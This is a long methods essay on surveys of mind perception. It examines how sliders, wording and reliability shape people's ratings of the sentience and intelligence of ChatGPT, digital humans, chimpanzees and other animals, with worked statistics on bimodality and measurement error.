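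"Sentient" is the riskiest word to use in a study meant to measure feeling separately from intelligence. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran pilot studies to find out what Americans mean by it. When 124 people defined the word themselves, they mentioned feeling, but also thinking, awareness and consciousness. Another 100 people ranked capacities by how closely they belonged to sentience. Emotions, pain and pleasure were prominent, but the results also included free will, self-awareness and humanlike intelligence. A respondent who thinks this way and calls a chimpanzee only partly sentient may mean that it isn't clever enough. Defining the term in the survey can avoid some of this confusion. Ladak and colleagues cite a survey that defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, in which 10%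 of US respondents believed that ChatGPT was sentient.

### "How intelligent" and lists of abilities

Asking how intelligent a being is leaves the definition to the respondent, who may think of school marks, quick calculation or common sense. She may also use different definitions for different beings. If she pictures a chimpanzee cracking nuts with a stone and a digital human solving equations, two sliders with the same label would measure different things.

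A list of abilities reduces this freedom, but the list may not match what people call intelligence. The agency dimension from 2007 includes self-control and telling right from wrong, which a brilliant person can lack. The choice of items can also shift the ratings considerably. Colombatto and colleagues found a mean of 59.4 for ChatGPT on a list of ten abilities that included reasoning, memory, communication and planning. Ladak and colleagues measured agency with only two questions, one about planning and working towards goals and one about self-control. ChatGPT came near the middle of their 14 AIs, whose means ran from 21.9 to 39.4, so it scored at least 20 points lower than on the longer list. The self-control question may explain part of this gap, because people can easily believe that ChatGPT knows a lot but may not see what impulses it would have to control. The studies also differ in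 other ways, including that participants in the second one rated people and animals as well as AIs.

Another approach is to have people rate targets between opposite adjectives instead of asking about abilities. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016) used it in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* because they worried that a question such as whether a robot feels hungry tests people's knowledge of robots more than their impression of them. They had 500 Japanese respondents rate seven targets on scales such as cold to warm and unintelligent to intelligent. The answers yielded an "emotion" dimension, which correlated at about 0.80 with experience as measured by the usual questions, and an "intelligence" dimension, which correlated at about 0.75 with agency.

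Robots and supercomputers scored higher than adult humans on the intelligence dimension. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that Japanese people may attribute more agency to machines than Westerners do. Another possible explanation is that "biological" and "natural" loaded negatively on this dimension, so a machine gained points just for being a machine. The emotion dimension has a similar problem. "Nice", "kind" and "friendly" were among the adjectives that loaded most strongly on it, and a respondent could rate a robot as nice without thinking that it feels anything.

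### What a longer list can reveal

A single question is quick, but an unusual reading of one word can change the whole answer. Averaging the answers to several questions reduces the effect of any one reading. Asking several questions also lets researchers see whether different parts of the concept behave differently, and Colombatto and colleagues' study found that they did.

Participants rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states, ten for intelligence and ten for experience. The ratings separated into the two intended groups, which explained 45.3% and 18.8% of the variance. Before or after the ratings, participants also took a quiz in which they guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. They then saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. These answers actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and they were right about 62% of the time,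 no more often than the participants' first guesses. When the answer they saw differed from theirs, participants switched 58% of the time.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, while those who gave it higher experience ratings switched somewhat less often, perhaps because they expected an emotional adviser to be less reliable about facts. Answers to the single question about consciousness had only a slight negative correlation with switching (−0.10), and the researchers' Bayesian analysis was inconclusive about whether there was any link. The researchers suggest that these answers combine views of intelligence and experience, whose opposite relationships with switching may cancel out. Consistent with this, consciousness ratings rose with both, though much more with experience. A researcher who asked only about consciousness might have concluded that people's beliefs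 about ChatGPT's mind have little to do with whether they follow its advice.

This is good evidence that respondents distinguish sentience from intelligence, at least for a chatbot. But the quiz shows only a correlation, and a task about populations favours intelligence. People might prefer an adviser with feelings in other tasks, such as giving advice about a divorce.

Longer lists also have drawbacks. Ladak and colleagues asked only two questions about each of four traits because every participant rated 13 entities, which already made 104 ratings. The average also depends on which items are on the list. Colombatto and colleagues' ten experience items include guilt, admiration, hope and resentment but not pain. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but a newborn baby or a chicken would probably score far lower on these items than on a slider for suffering. A list can also be consistent without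 measuring what researchers want it to measure. HRI Scale Database's *Dimensions of Mind Perception (MMP35)* (2025), an entry on the psychologist Bertram Malle's multi-item scale, includes a measure of reliability but no test of validity.

### AIs and animals on the same scales

Ratings of one being are hard to judge without others for comparison. Ladak and colleagues had 975 US participants rate 14 AIs and 12 other entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, on scales from 0 to 100. They measured experience by averaging the questions about pain and pleasure:

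| | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 4.0 | Close to the lowest mean, 3.6 for a plate |
| Lowest-rated AI | 21.9 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 4.9 (Roomba, a vacuum cleaner) |
| Highest-rated AI | 39.4 (Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy) | 16.9 (Jennie) |
| Ant | Above every AI | Above every AI, but lowest of the five animals |
| Chimpanzee | Far above every AI | Far above every AI |
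| Adult human | 93.7 | 96.9 |

Participants gave Jennie the least agency and the most experience of the AIs, which is hard to explain if they were only rating how impressive each machine was. They also gave ants more agency than chickens but less experience. The descriptions may have contributed to this, since the ant's mentioned building nests and finding food with other ants, while the chicken's began with laying eggs.

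All 14 AIs also scored below the ant on moral patiency, a measure of how much it matters how others treat an entity. An AI matched the chimpanzee only on moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, where Tesla's self-driving car had a mean score of 54.6.

The chimpanzee's lead in agency is at odds with two other studies. In 2007, as Ladak and colleagues point out, Kismet's agency was rated between that of the chimpanzee and that of the five-year-old girl. That chimpanzee was a two-year-old called Toby, whereas participants in the later comparison read about a species that uses tools and has a complex social life. Respondents to the 2024 survey rated digital humans as more intelligent than chimpanzees, but digital humans are exact copies of people, so they would be expected to get a higher intelligence rating than a robot puppy. Whether people rate machines as cleverer than apes therefore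 depends on which machine, ape and question the researcher chooses.

### How far the measures overlap

Correlations between measures vary just as much. In Pauketat and colleagues' four experiments, 2,702 participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. They then rated its autonomy, its sentience and its mind in general, with six sliders for each. Across the experiments, the correlations between these three measures ranged from 0.16 to 0.89. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, which here ranged from about 3% to 79%.

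The highest correlations, 0.84 to 0.89, were between sentience and mind in general, as expected given that both measures contain questions about feelings. The correlation between sentience and autonomy is more informative. It reached 0.78 in the experiment that described only whether Corion was sentient. Participants in that experiment had to guess how autonomous Corion was, and they seem to have based the guess on its feelings. Two later experiments varied autonomy and sentience independently, which gave participants a reason to rate one high and the other low. A factor analysis of the individual questions also separated sentience from autonomy.

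The correlation between people's ratings of feeling and of other mental capacities depends on which beings they rate and what they know about them. If every being in a study has both capacities or neither, the two ratings will look almost like a single measure.

### Why the ratings rise together for animals

People who think a familiar animal is more intelligent mostly think it is more sentient too. In *Animal Images Database*, Possidónio, Graça and colleagues (2019) had 509 Portuguese participants rate pictures of 120 animals on seven-point scales, including one for the capacity to think and one for the capacity to feel. The two ratings correlated strongly. Possidónio and colleagues appear to have calculated this correlation across participants, using each person's average for 12 animals, so it may partly reflect some people giving animals in general higher ratings on both scales, as pet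 owners did. The ranking of animal groups is better evidence that the two go together. Mammals ranked first on both scales, while clams and their relatives, along with worms and leeches, were at or near the bottom of both.

One likely reason is that people judge both capacities by how closely an animal resembles a human. A chimpanzee's expressive face, hands and complicated social life can each suggest both thought and feeling. People may also infer one capacity from the other. Possidónio and colleagues mention the idea that thought seems necessary for a rich emotional life, since an animal that can't remember or imagine anything could hardly feel regret. The gate effect proposed by Chiarella and colleagues would also link the two ratings, because signs of reasoning would count towards feeling. The belief that sentience depends on cognitive ability could shape people's ratings even though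 *Animal sentience*, the review that quotes Bentham, calls it a misconception.

Ratings of sentience and intelligence can rise together and still be at different levels. The participants in Portugal gave 57% of the animals a high rating for feeling but only 33% a high rating for thinking. Similarly, participants in the 2024 survey rated chimpanzees' capacity to suffer much higher than their intelligence. People seem to require less of an animal before they say it has feelings than before they call it intelligent.

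For digital humans, the usual cues no longer suggest similar ratings for sentience and intelligence. People are used to machines that calculate, remember and answer questions, but few think that their phone suffers. A description of a simulated brain therefore gives respondents an easy reason to raise the intelligence rating. But Weisman and colleagues found that people group pain with hunger and tiredness. People associate all three with a living body. The vignette said that digital humans have simulated bodies, but respondents may not think that a simulated body can feel hunger.

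This explains why the averages differ, but individual respondents may still have seen a connection between the two questions. Those who accepted the description had a reason to rate both sentience and intelligence high, and those who pictured an ordinary computer may have rated both fairly low. People who rated digital humans as more intelligent could therefore also have rated them as more sentient, even though the average intelligence rating is 23 points higher than the average sentience rating.

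## The slider and the meaning of its numbers

Respondents gave every rating in the 2024 survey by moving a slider. The slider itself can shift an answer by a few points, and two people who choose the same position can mean quite different things by it. Researchers know more about the slider's effects because they are easier to measure, but the differences in meaning probably matter more for interpreting the results.

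### Sliders, lines and labelled points

Online surveys usually collect ratings in one of three ways. A slider has a handle that the respondent drags to her answer. A visual analogue scale is a bare line with labelled ends, and she clicks on it to mark her answer. A Likert scale offers a few separate points, usually five or seven, with labels on at least the outer ones. *The Effect of Visual Appearance on the Performance of Continuous Sliders*, by Matejka, Glueck and colleagues, dates the visual analogue scale to 1921, when factory foremen used it to rate their workers.

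To measure how much error a scale adds, researchers need to know what answer each person meant to give, and for a question about suffering they don't. Angelike and Reips (2026), in *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*, got round this by telling people where to aim. Their 222 participants had to mark 13 percentages, such as 25% or 90%, twice each on a line running from 0 to 100%. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of five scales and measured how far the marks landed from the targets:

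| Scale | Participants | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Visual analogue scale | 45 | 2.72 |
| Slider, handle starting in the centre | 38 | 3.35 |
| Slider, handle starting on the left | 48 | 3.80 |
| Slider, handle starting on the right | 42 | 3.54 |
| Standard web-page slider, with a large handle starting in the centre | 49 | 3.88 |

The four sliders together had an average error of 3.66 points, 0.94 more than that of the visual analogue scale. People's errors also varied more from one mark to the next when they used a slider. The differences among the four sliders could easily be due to chance. Angelike and Reips had switched off clicking on the sliders, so people had to drag the handle. Web-page sliders normally allow both clicking and dragging, and the researchers expect errors on those sliders to fall between those of the two kinds of scale. The 23 people who used smartphones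 had larger errors than those at computers, 4.77 points compared with 3.32.

An error of three or four points in placing the slider hardly affects an average over 200 people, because misses to the left and right mostly cancel out. It matters more for a single answer, so if one respondent gives a chimpanzee 84 and another gives it 87, the difference means little.

Studies comparing sliders with Likert scales have not found either to be clearly better. In *Slider versus Likert scales* (Vollbracht, Ottenstein and colleagues, 2026), 406 people reported their moods on their phones up to four times a day for three weeks. About half used a five-point scale and the rest used a line with 101 positions. The researchers call the line a slider, but it had no starting position, so it worked like a visual analogue scale. The two formats were about equally reliable, as measured by how closely answers to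 several questions about the same mood agreed, and about equally valid, as judged by how mood ratings related to stress. Careless answers were slightly more common on the line, at 2.1% of occasions compared with 1.1% on the five-point scale.

The line did better in a smaller experiment. Haslbeck, Jover Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment*, followed students for two weeks, 63 of them using a seven-point scale and 56 using a line (a visual analogue scale). Average mood ratings on the line correlated much more strongly with scores on questionnaires about mental health symptoms. Students using the line also chose exactly zero less often.

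Both studies asked people about their own moods, which they can notice directly. Nobody can directly notice a digital human's moods, and a scale with 101 positions lets respondents record finer distinctions than they can make. Haslbeck and colleagues point out that labelling each option leaves less room for personal interpretation. If an option were labelled "about half as much as a typical human", researchers would know what a respondent meant by choosing it, which they don't when she leaves the handle at 50.

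### Where the handle starts

Some people leave a slider's handle where it starts. *Where Should I Start?* (Liu and Conrad, 2019) reports four web experiments, with between 490 and 3,744 participants, that varied the starting position. On 101-point sliders, significantly more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the handle started at that number. The starting position had no consistent effect of this kind on sliders with 7 or 21 positions. Hiding the handle until the respondent clicked or touched the line avoided the problem, but more people then skipped the 101-point questions.

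Angelike and Reips note that if a slider's handle starts on a valid number, researchers can't tell someone who chose that number from someone who ignored the question. In a survey about digital humans, a handle starting at 50 would make skipped questions look like moderate opinions.

Dragging itself also affects answers. *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments* (Brucks and Levav, 2025) compared sliders with rows of buttons in experiments with 22,722 participants. Both formats started at the same position, which didn't count as an answer, so everyone had to move off it. In the first experiment, 5,426 people answered questions on nine kinds of topic, including moral judgments, on a scale from 1 to 8. The average was 4.75 with the slider and 4.95 with the buttons, a difference equal to about 3 points on a slider from 0 to 100. When the handle started on the right,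 the slider produced higher answers than the buttons.

Brucks and Levav's explanation is that people make up their minds while they drag the handle. They consider each option as the handle passes over it, and they are more likely to choose an option that gets more attention. Consistent with this, the slider lowered answers only when people dragged the handle, not when they clicked straight on their answer. Eye tracking showed that people who dragged looked relatively more at the options near the start.

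This also suggests why Angelike and Reips found no clear effect of the starting position. A person told to mark 40% doesn't have to decide where to stop while moving the handle. *Clicks, Drags, and Whips* (Blumberg, 2025) reports a similar exception among people who already know that they want the end of the scale. They flick the handle straight there, which the researchers called "whipping". The pull towards the start should therefore be strongest for people who are unsure, and more people are probably unsure about digital humans than about chimpanzees.

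Allen and Caviola's written description of their sliders gives the range and the end labels, but not where the handle started, whether respondents could click on the line, or whether they saw a number as they moved the handle. We can still estimate how much the dragging effect could matter. Brucks and Levav found an average effect of 0.154 standard deviations across all their experiments. The sentience ratings had standard deviations of 36.5 points for digital humans and 17.3 for chimpanzees, so if everyone dragged from the left, the means might be too low by about 5.6 and 2.7 points respectively. Correcting for this would reduce the gap between the means from 33.6 points to about 31.

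Whether the screen showed a number also affects how precisely an answer can be interpreted. Someone who sees "50" appear above the handle may stop there because it is exactly half, but with only a line to go by, they may mean "somewhere around the middle" and the computer will still record an exact number.

After the conversation with the AI model, Allen and Caviola showed participants their earlier answers and asked them to revise an answer only if their view had changed. Gosney (2024), in *Slider-scale Initiation Point, Post-stimulus*, asks whether a repeated slider like this should start at zero or at the earlier answer. Starting at the earlier answer makes it easy to report no change, but some people may leave the handle alone out of laziness. Starting at zero makes everyone answer again, but people whose views haven't changed may miss their earlier position by a few points.

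### Three people who answer 50

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla all read the description of digital humans and set the suffering slider to 50.

Ana is sure that digital humans would suffer, but she thinks their suffering would be duller than ours, about half as bad. She has answered the question as Allen and Caviola worded it, because they asked "how capable" digital humans would be, and both ends of the slider refer to amounts of capacity.

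Ben thinks a simulation is about equally likely to feel something or nothing, and he has no opinion about how much it might feel. The slider has no option for uncertainty, so he records his as a number in the middle.

Carla doesn't know. She finds the question baffling, so she stops the slider in the middle, which seems the least committal choice. Haslbeck and colleagues mention earlier research in which respondents likewise often chose the middle category when they were undecided or unsure what a question meant.

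People also choose the middle when they have no particular reason to be undecided. Matejka and colleagues had people rate how black 50 evenly spaced shades of grey were, with each person using one version of a visual analogue scale. Accurate ratings would have spread evenly along the line. Instead, answers clustered slightly around the centre even on a bare line, and when the line had five tick marks, the centre received more than five times as many answers as it would have if everyone had rated accurately.

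Two further questions would separate Ana from Ben. Researchers could ask for the chance that digital humans would be able to suffer at all, and then for how much they could suffer if so, compared with a typical human. Multiplying the two answers gives an expected capacity, which is an average over the possibilities weighted by how likely each one is:

| | Chance of any suffering | Capacity if they can suffer | Expected capacity |
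|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| Ben, if he imagines suffering like ours | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Ben, if he imagines only faint suffering | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| Carla | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | None |

Ben's 50 is therefore ambiguous even when we know he means a probability. It is consistent with an expected capacity as high as Ana's or one only a fifth as large.

The difference between Ana and Ben affects what they would do. If scientists proved that digital humans can suffer, Ben would raise his rating, perhaps to 100, while Ana would have no reason to change hers. If a company proposed a painful experiment on a digital human, Ana would see a definite but moderate harm, while Ben would see an even chance of something as bad as hurting a person. If Ben dislikes gambling with serious harm, he might want a stricter rule than Ana does.

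Ratings of chimpanzees and digital humans may differ in the same way. Since hardly anyone doubts that chimpanzees can feel pain, a rating of 87 for a chimpanzee is probably an opinion about how much it can feel. Many people doubt that a computer simulation can feel anything, and a rating of 54 for a digital human could mostly reflect that doubt. If so, the gap between the averages is partly a comparison of how much chimpanzees suffer with how likely digital humans are to suffer.

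A "don't know" button would handle cases like Carla's, but some people who could have given a considered answer would press it to save effort, and the remaining sample would have stronger opinions than the public. Researchers could instead keep the slider for everyone and ask afterwards how sure each person was.

### Compared to a typical human

Rating scales often leave people to choose their own standard. In an example from Haslbeck and colleagues, a person rating her sadness may compare it with how sad she usually is or with how sad other people seem. Similarly, without a stated standard for rating animals, one respondent could give a chimpanzee 95 because it is very sensitive for an animal, and another could give it 70 because it is less sensitive than a person, even though they agree about how sensitive chimpanzees are.

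The phrase "compared to typical (biological) humans" removes that ambiguity by setting the top of the scale at a familiar being. The label at the other end sets the bottom at no capacity at all. The phrase also applies the same standard to both beings, so a respondent can't judge the chimpanzee against other animals and the digital human against other computers.

The slider doesn't specify what respondents should compare. A chimpanzee with a broken arm might feel as much pain as a person with the same injury, but the person might also worry about losing a job. Someone who thinks of the intensity of pain could give the chimpanzee 100, and someone who thinks of the variety of ways to suffer could give it 60. The labels also don't specify how to space the numbers between them, which affects any statement about ratios.

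Suppose two people both believe that one animal has 10% of a human's capacity to suffer and another has 40%. The first person rates the animals 10 and 40. The second person's ratings rise faster at the low end of the slider, as they might if she feels that the step from nothing to something is a big one. If her ratings follow the square root of the capacity, she rates the animals 32 (100 × √0.10) and 63 (100 × √0.40). She gives the second animal only twice the rating of the first, although she believes it has four times the capacity.

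The same thing could happen with chimpanzees and digital humans. If a respondent rates them 87 and 54 and reports directly, she means that chimpanzees have 1.6 times the capacity of digital humans. If she uses the square-root scale, she means capacities of about 76% and 29%, a ratio of 2.6. When Caviola says that participants attributed about half as much sentience to digital humans as to biological ones, he assumes that they reported directly.

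Researchers disagree about whether slider answers can be treated as interval measurements, in which a step of 10 points means the same amount everywhere on the scale. *Slider scales and web-based surveys* objects to treating them this way. Angelike and Reips cite studies that support equal steps for visual analogue scales, including some in which patients rated their own pain. They also found that people can place given percentages on a line quite accurately, though they tend to put those between 10% and 50% somewhat too low.

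These findings show that people can translate a number into a position on the slider, but not that they have such a number in mind when they think about a digital human's suffering. The order of the averages is safer to rely on than their ratio, because two people who space the slider differently will still put the same being higher.

The standard also varies between surveys. When Colombatto and colleagues asked about ChatGPT, the top of their scale meant that it "clearly has" conscious experiences, with no mention of humans. A respondent who was certain that ChatGPT had some faint experience could reasonably choose 100 on that scale, but would have to choose something near 0 on Allen and Caviola's slider. We therefore can't conclude from ChatGPT's 21.5 and the digital humans' 53.7 that people see two and a half times as much sentience in a digital human as in ChatGPT.

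### Two-thirds of Americans and ChatGPT

The best-known result affected by this ambiguity comes from *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), for which Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans in 2023. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness from 1 to 100, and 67% chose a number above 1. In a statement from the University of Waterloo, where she works, Colombatto concluded that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality".

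Descriptions of the result differ on what the numbers meant. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* says the scale measured confidence, with 100 meaning complete confidence. In the student newspaper Imprint, Colombatto herself said it measured how conscious people think ChatGPT is, from a little to as conscious as a human. If the scale measured confidence, a person who answered 5 almost certainly thinks ChatGPT isn't conscious, but if it measured degree, she thinks ChatGPT is slightly conscious.

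On PRISM's podcast, Caviola said he didn't doubt the data behind the 67% figure but gave two reasons to interpret them differently. First, people who are even slightly unsure will choose something a little above the lowest point, so a count of everyone above that point includes many sceptics. Second, a rating means little until the same people have rated other beings. In his study with Ladak, ChatGPT's average of about 10 looked very low compared with an ant's 45.

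Later data support the first reason. When Colombatto and colleagues repeated the question with 410 people in mid-2024, the share answering above 1, the lowest point, had fallen to 57%. The median was only 6, meaning that at least half of the sample gave ChatGPT 6 or less. There is therefore a majority who see some possibility of consciousness if everyone above 1 is counted, but not if only those above 6 are. This also fits the students who avoided exact zeros on a visual analogue scale, since a finer scale makes it easy to express a small reservation.

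The fall from 67% to 57% is larger than chance would usually produce, but it is hard to interpret. The quiz that the later participants took probably didn't cause it, because those who took the quiz before rating ChatGPT gave slightly higher ratings than those who took it afterwards. Both surveys are old for a technology that has changed so quickly, so they are weak evidence of what people think of the AI systems they use today.

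Caviola's argument doesn't apply to everyone who gave a rating above the lowest point. The mean was 21.5 and the median was 6, so a minority must have given much higher ratings. These people weren't just leaving room for doubt, and calling the public sceptical would overlook them.

### What an average of 54 can hide

For digital humans, the average can also mislead because few people may have answered near it. Suppose that 35% of respondents set the suffering slider to 10, 25% set it to 50 and 40% set it to 95. The mean would be 54 and the standard deviation about 37, close to the published figures of 53.7 and 36.5, but only a quarter of respondents would be near the mean.

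The published figures are enough to test whether most of the real respondents could have belonged to a single group, though they don't show where those respondents stood. A set of answers is single-peaked if its histogram rises to one peak and then never rises again. On a scale from 0 to 100, the variance of such answers, which is the square of the standard deviation, can't exceed one ninth of the squared range. This limit is 10,000 ÷ 9, or about 1,111, so the standard deviation can't exceed about 33.3.

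Answers reach that limit when a third of them are at 100 and the rest are spread evenly along the slider. The mean is ⅓ × 100 + ⅔ × 50, or 66.7. Numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100 have an average square of 3,333, so the average square of all the answers is ⅓ × 10,000 + ⅔ × 3,333, or 5,556. The variance is the average square minus the square of the mean, which is 5,556 − 4,444, or 1,111. Moving more answers from the middle to the empty end would increase the spread further but also create a second peak there.

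Answers can reach 33.3 only if their mean is 66.7 or, in the mirror image, 33.3. For a mean of 53.7, the same construction allows only 7.4% of answers at 100, with the rest spread evenly. The average square is then 0.074 × 10,000 + 0.926 × 3,333, or about 3,827. Subtracting the square of 53.7 leaves 943, so the highest possible standard deviation is 30.7. Repeating this for each of the survey's averages gives the following limits:

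| Rating | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest possible with one peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, intelligence | 57.2 | 23.8 | 32.0 |
| Chimpanzees, sentience | 87.3 | 17.3 | 26.2 |
| Chimpanzees, harm | 83.9 | 21.6 | 28.5 |
| Digital humans, intelligence | 76.6 | 24.9 | 31.8 |
| Digital humans, sentience | 53.7 | **36.5** | 30.7 |
| Digital humans, harm | 44.4 | **36.1** | 31.4 |

Only the sentience and harm ratings of digital humans have standard deviations above their limits, by 5.8 and 4.7 points respectively. About 200 people gave each set of ratings, so the usual formula puts the standard error of the standard deviation at 36.5 ÷ √400, or about 1.8 points. The formula assumes bell-shaped answers and overstates the error for answers as spread out as these. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either excess, and both sets of ratings probably have at least two peaks.

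Uncertainty in the means also makes little difference. If the true mean for sentience were 59 instead of 53.7, the limit would rise only to 32.4. Against the general limit of 33.3, the excesses shrink to 3.2 and 2.8 points, which are less than two standard errors by the same formula. The case for separate groups therefore depends partly on using the means as well as the standard deviations.

Sliders might themselves create some clusters. Haslbeck and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of seven datasets in which answers on visual analogue scales had multiple peaks more often than answers on Likert scales. However, that analysis compared different studies with different questions. Matejka and colleagues found that answers piled up at the ends of the line, especially the black end. But Allen and Caviola's participants used the same kind of slider to rate digital humans' intelligence, and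 those answers stayed well within the limit. Clumsy dragging can't explain the spread either. Even if it had added random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, removing them would lower the standard deviation of the answers only from 36.5 to √(36.5² − 5²), or 36.2.

People seem to have disagreed about digital humans' feelings in a way that they didn't about digital humans' intelligence or about chimpanzees. One group probably accepted that an exact copy of a person would suffer and another rejected it, with perhaps a third group, like Carla, in the middle. Caviola told PRISM that the averages for Emma also combined many quite high ratings with many extremely low ones, and that he worries this could lead to social conflict. If nearly everyone thought that digital humans had about half a human's feelings, the public might settle on modest protections for them, but that would be much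 harder if people were split between thinking they had all of a human's feelings and thinking they had none.

A split also changes what a rise in the average would mean. If the mean went up by 10 points, everyone might have become slightly more sympathetic, or one person in ten might have gone from 0 to 100 while the rest stayed the same. Researchers can show which happened by publishing a histogram, or at least the shares of people near the bottom, middle and top of the scale. Allen and Caviola have made their anonymised data public, so anyone can draw a histogram for their survey.

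## How stable the ratings are

A person who set the slider to 50 for digital humans in July 2024 might have set it to 30 or 70 a month later without having learned anything new. If many people's answers change like this, one rating doesn't reliably show what a person usually thinks. The sample average can still be precise, because most of the changes cancel out. Researchers have measured how much answers change over time for several questionnaires about animals, robots and objects, but apparently never for single sliders like those in the 2024 survey.

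### What reliability means

Test–retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's answers to the same question on two occasions. At 1, the first answers predict the second perfectly, and at 0 they don't help at all. A shift that everyone shares doesn't affect an ordinary correlation, so it would still be 1 if everyone's second answer were exactly 10 points higher. Some researchers therefore use an intraclass correlation, one version of which also counts such shifts as inconsistency. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) applies the usual cut-offs for intraclass correlations to its own questionnaire: below 0.50 is poor, 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 is good and above 0.90 is excellent.

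Internal consistency is how closely people's answers to several questions about the same thing agree on a single occasion. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1. It doesn't apply to a single slider because measuring it takes at least two questions.

Raters agree when different people give the same being similar numbers. Agreement can be low even when test–retest reliability is high. If one person rates digital humans 10 every month and another rates them 90 every month, they disagree strongly, but each person's ratings are perfectly stable. So the wide spread in ratings of digital humans is not evidence that people answered at random.

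Many studies report only internal consistency, because measuring it takes one survey instead of two. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), for example, calls a 16-question scale of robot mind perception "highly reliable" because its alpha was 0.94 among 64 people. This alpha shows that answers to the 16 questions were correlated that day, but a good mood or a striking video could have raised all of them at once.

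Alpha also depends on the number of questions. *Attachment as the Catalyst for the Attribution of Complex Cognition and Emotion*, a study of how people see their cats, used a four-question scale of belief in animal minds and found an alpha of 0.62. *Attitudes to the use of animals in biomedical research* asked four such questions about each of five kinds of animal, 20 in all, and found 0.91. The standard Spearman-Brown formula predicts that making the first scale five times as long, with questions of the same quality, would raise its alpha to (5 × 0.619) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.619), or 0.89. The extra length alone could therefore explain nearly all of the difference between the two studies.

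### One person's rating and the average of 200

We can think of each rating as a person's usual answer plus a random error on the day. If the errors are unrelated to the usual answers, the test–retest reliability, r, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between people's usual answers. The remaining share, 1 − r, comes from the errors. The typical size of an error, called the standard error of measurement, is therefore the standard deviation (SD) multiplied by the square root of that remaining share:

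SD × √(1 − r)

The sentience ratings of digital humans had a standard deviation of 36.5. Nobody has measured their reliability, but if we assume it is 0.70, the standard error of measurement is 36.5 × √0.30, or about 20 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, someone whose usual answer is 50 would answer between 30 and 70 about two-thirds of the time. The difference between two answers from the same person would have a larger standard deviation, 20 × √2 or about 28 points, because both answers contain an error.

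The assumed reliability makes a large difference to the result:

| Assumed reliability | Typical error, digital humans | Typical error, chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25.8 points | 12.2 points |
| 0.70 | 20.0 points | 9.5 points |
| 0.90 | 11.5 points | 5.5 points |

The ratings of two beings can differ in reliability even when the errors are the same size. If each person's answers varied by 9.5 points for both beings, the reliability would be 0.70 for chimpanzees but 0.93 for digital humans, because people disagree more about digital humans and an error of that size would rarely change the order of their ratings. Errors in points are therefore better than correlations for comparing how steady the answers about two beings are.

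The mean of many ratings is much less uncertain. For 200 people, its standard error is 36.5 ÷ √200, or about 2.6 points. This includes the day-to-day errors, since they contribute to the 36.5, but most of it comes from chance differences in which 200 people took part. If the same 200 people answered again, their errors alone would typically move the mean by only 28 ÷ √200, or about 2 points.

These formulas assume that everyone's ratings are equally changeable, which is probably wrong for ratings of digital humans. People with a firm view may choose the same end of the slider every time, while someone as baffled as Carla could choose almost any point on it. An average error of 20 points might consist of small errors for most people and very large ones for a few.

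Errors in individual ratings also make the link between one rating and another look weaker than it is. Suppose that each extra point in someone's usual sentience rating adds 0.9 points to her harm rating, but researchers have only the sentience rating she gave on one day. More of the people who answered 90 were rating above their usual level than below it. With a reliability of 0.70 and a mean of 53.7, their average on another day would be about 53.7 + 0.70 × 36.3, or 79. Their harm ratings reflect that lower, usual belief, so the line researchers fit through the data is too flat. Its slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability of the sentience ratings, 0.9 × 0.70, or 0.63.

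Errors in the harm rating would add scatter around the line but wouldn't flatten it. The rule also assumes that errors in the two ratings are unrelated. When people move both sliders within a minute, a generous mood could raise both ratings, which would make the slope steeper.

### Measurements for similar questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire of this kind comes from *Who Sees Human?* by Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010), which presents it as a measure of stable differences in how readily people see human qualities in other things. Its 15 questions, listed in HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025), include ones about how far a cheetah experiences emotions, the average robot has consciousness and the average mountain has free will. The questionnaire's internal consistency was 0.80 in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism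 and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*.

Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019), in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, gave this questionnaire to 53 young adults, mostly students, twice in one week. The correlation between the total scores was 0.84. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.91. Participants spent an hour with a small robot before answering each time. They moved their heads in time with it in only one session, which might have lowered the correlation slightly. Heijnen and colleagues used the average of each person's two scores in their analysis, reasoning that it would reflect general tendencies better than a single score. Averaging slider ratings from two occasions would also help. If the slider's reliability were 0.70, the typical error would fall from 20 points to 14.

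David and colleagues (2025), in *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale*, came closer to testing ratings of a single being. They showed people a picture of a crocheted cactus and asked questions such as whether it could think, get lonely, or be scared or calm. Among 276 adults who answered again about two weeks later, the intraclass correlation was 0.78. Internal consistency in the first survey was 0.94, so using it alone to judge stability would have made the scores seem more stable than they were. Among 79 children, the intraclass correlation was 0.60 on a six-question version. The researchers had dropped a question about whether the cactus could be kind or mean, partly because the children's answers to it were too inconsistent over time. Most adults answered "no" to every kind of question about the cactus, so the result may not apply to a being people disagree about.

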